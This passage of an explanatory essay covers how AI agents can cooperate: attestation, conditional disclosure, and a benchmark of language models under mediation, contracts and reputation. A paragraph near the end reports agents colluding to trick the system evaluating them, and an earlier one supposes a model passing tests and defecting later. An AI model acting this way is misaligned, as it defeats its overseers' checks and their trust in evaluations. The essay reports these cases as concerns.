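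But a fingerprint reintroduces the extra-space problem. If one character of the prompt changes, the hash changes completely, and nothing in the new hash shows that the difference was trivial. An agent that cooperates only with fingerprints it recognises is a CliqueBot with a list of approved programs, the design that Barasz and colleagues found inelegant. Attestation helps an intent reader only if it comes with something the reader can interpret, such as the prompt behind the hash. The weights would remain uninterpretable even if the chip proved they were the right ones.

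Developers could have a trusted laboratory test a model and sign a statement that the model with a given fingerprint reciprocates. The other agent would then rely on the laboratory's judgement. The laboratory would still learn about the model mainly by querying it, so a model that recognises tests could pass them and defect later. Developers could also put the final decision in a short, readable program that consults the neural network, and attest that the agent runs this program. Outsiders could then verify the conditions under which the program cooperates, though the agent would again be partly a rigid program.

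### Disclosing information on conditions

An agent that could prove how it works may still have reason not to. A buyer's AI agent might have a prompt that commits it to fair dealing and also states the highest price its owner will pay. Showing the seller this prompt would prove the commitment but also reveal the price limit.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, propose that agents disclose private information only to partners whose programs meet certain conditions. In their example, adapted from earlier work on the causes of war, two countries dispute territory. The first offers a split without knowing how strong the second's army is, and if the second refuses, they fight. Inspectors could find out the army's strength, but they would also discover its weak point, and the first country could then profit from a sneak attack on it.

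Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. If the second country is strong, it wins 60% of the time and expects 0.5 from a war. If it is weak, it wins 20% of the time and expects 0.1. If the first country thinks there is a 30% chance that the second is strong, it does best to offer 0.1. A weak country accepts, but a strong one refuses and fights, which leaves it with 0.5 and the first country with 0.3 on average. Both would have done better with any split that gave the strong country between 0.5 and 0.7. The strong country could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but if that exposed it to a sneak attack costing it 0.3, even a share of 0.7 would leave it with only 0.4. It expects 0.5 from war, so it refuses the inspection.

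Strong parties often have a reason to prove their strength, so others can infer that those who stay silent are weak. But in the example, the strong country also stays silent, because disclosure would expose its weak point. With conditional disclosure, each side submits a program that reveals its information only if the other's program is committed to an agreed deal, which here would include not attacking. Otherwise, the program reveals nothing and carries out an agreed punishment. It must withhold the information because the other player might use it to escape the punishment.

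DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with these abilities can reach any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure under punishment, including every efficient outcome that meets this condition. Their first construction recognises only particular programs, so it shares CliqueBot's weakness. They therefore add a version based on the ε-grounded FairBot, which bases its choice on what the other program does. In that version, no player can gain more than a small amount by switching programs.

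The remedy is partial because agents still need to see each other's commitments. They can keep their strengths, prices and weak points private, but each has to read the other's commitment first, and false disclosures must be impossible. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current systems don't meet these conditions and present the result as an upper bound on what transparent agents could achieve. Attestation of a short disclosure program might help meet them.

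### Cooperating without reading the other agent

Agents can also cooperate by changing the game so that they have less need to understand each other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of doing this with six language models from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games, for more than 50,000 decisions.

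- **Repetition.** The same players meet again after each round with a probability of 80%, and they see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent moves. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on back.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator whose complete plan is public.
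- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves.

A mediator can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by cooperating for both players if both delegate to it and defecting for a player that delegates alone. At the payoffs used here, delegating earns 3 if the other player delegates too, while refusing earns at most 1. If the other player refuses, delegating earns the same as defecting. So delegating is never worse than defecting, and neither player has to know anything about the other's code, prompt or purpose. A simple contract can also work. If a defector must pay a cooperating partner 3, then defecting on a cooperator earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

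The table gives the average results over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the results after the more successful models have become more common, which the researchers couldn't calculate for reputation.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
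| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's moves only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation and contracts are the most relevant to scheme mismatch, because they replace two private tests with one public rule. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal took effect. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval between 70% and 90% of the time. Agents that can't inspect each other can thus still agree on a rule that both can inspect. But they need a mediator both trust or some way to enforce payments, and two agents with no shared institution may have neither.

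### Does one-shot defection depend on what the agents see?

With no mechanism, the newer models in Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark almost always defected, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, so the contrast is between one older model and five newer versions. GPT-4o's cooperation doesn't look like goodwill, since it sometimes recognised that an action was better in every case and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Glass summarises the benchmark as showing that stronger reasoners defect more readily in one-shot play, but that pattern comes from earlier studies, which Tewolde and colleagues cite as background.

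Some evidence supports Glass's suggestion that one-shot defection depends as much on what the models can see as on the models themselves. The models were told to maximise their own points, and defecting does that when nothing connects the two players' choices. The same models cooperated far more once mediators, contracts or repetition made cooperating the better way to earn points. Most of the models in the study by Kundu and colleagues also cooperated far more once they learned that the other player was similar enough to them.

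But reading the other agent gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate only if the other agent can also see or predict its move. Cooperation therefore depends as much on what others can see of an agent as on what the agent can see of them.

The results on reputation also fit poorly with the suggestion. Reputation gives players information about their partners' conduct, yet it was the least effective of the four mechanisms. The fuller histories made things worse, as did showing more past rounds. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They also mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions or strategy in 58% of their decisions, far more often than under the other mechanisms.

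This doesn't refute Glass, because a record of moves is much harder to interpret than a written policy. A past defection may have been exploitation or a justified punishment, and a reader can tell which only by tracing the earlier encounters. Still, the result shows that a language model can cooperate less when it has more information about its partner. Neither study tested the claim directly, and Tewolde and colleagues leave games in which players read each other's programs to future work.

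### Copies and separately built agents

Experiments often pair a model with itself, which is the easiest case for cooperation because each side can expect the other to decide as it does. Glass calls this the degenerate case of two correlated decision processes. Two copies also share the same idea of what counts as cooperative, habits for settling ties and blind spots. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that either could recognise a cooperator designed differently.

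Four of the eight programs in the full-information experiment cooperate with their own copies: the constant cooperator, TitForTatBot, EBot and FairBot. But when these four are paired with each other, only three of the six pairs cooperate, and all three failures involve EBot.

Copies may also cooperate for reasons that would not apply to outsiders. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents worked together to trick the system that was evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Such cooperation is a serious concern for anyone who relies on AI systems to check each other. But all the agents came from one developer and shared a goal, so the case is weak evidence about agents that represent competing owners.

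The CoopEval matches are more informative because their models come from four developers. With equal numbers of each model, even the best mechanism captured only 80% of the possible gain. The near-perfect scores after selection again depend partly on which models remained, since three of the six models died out in the public goods game with contracts. When Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt, where an agent has no reason to defect on a partner it expects to cooperate, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still regularly missed the better outcome.

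These matches are also easier than meetings between separately deployed agents would be, because every model received the same description of the game and the same instruction to maximise its own points. One owner of a deployed agent may tell it never to accept less than an equal share, while another may tell its agent to always avoid conflict. The two agents could run on the same model and still apply different tests, so agents from the same developer won't necessarily behave like copies.
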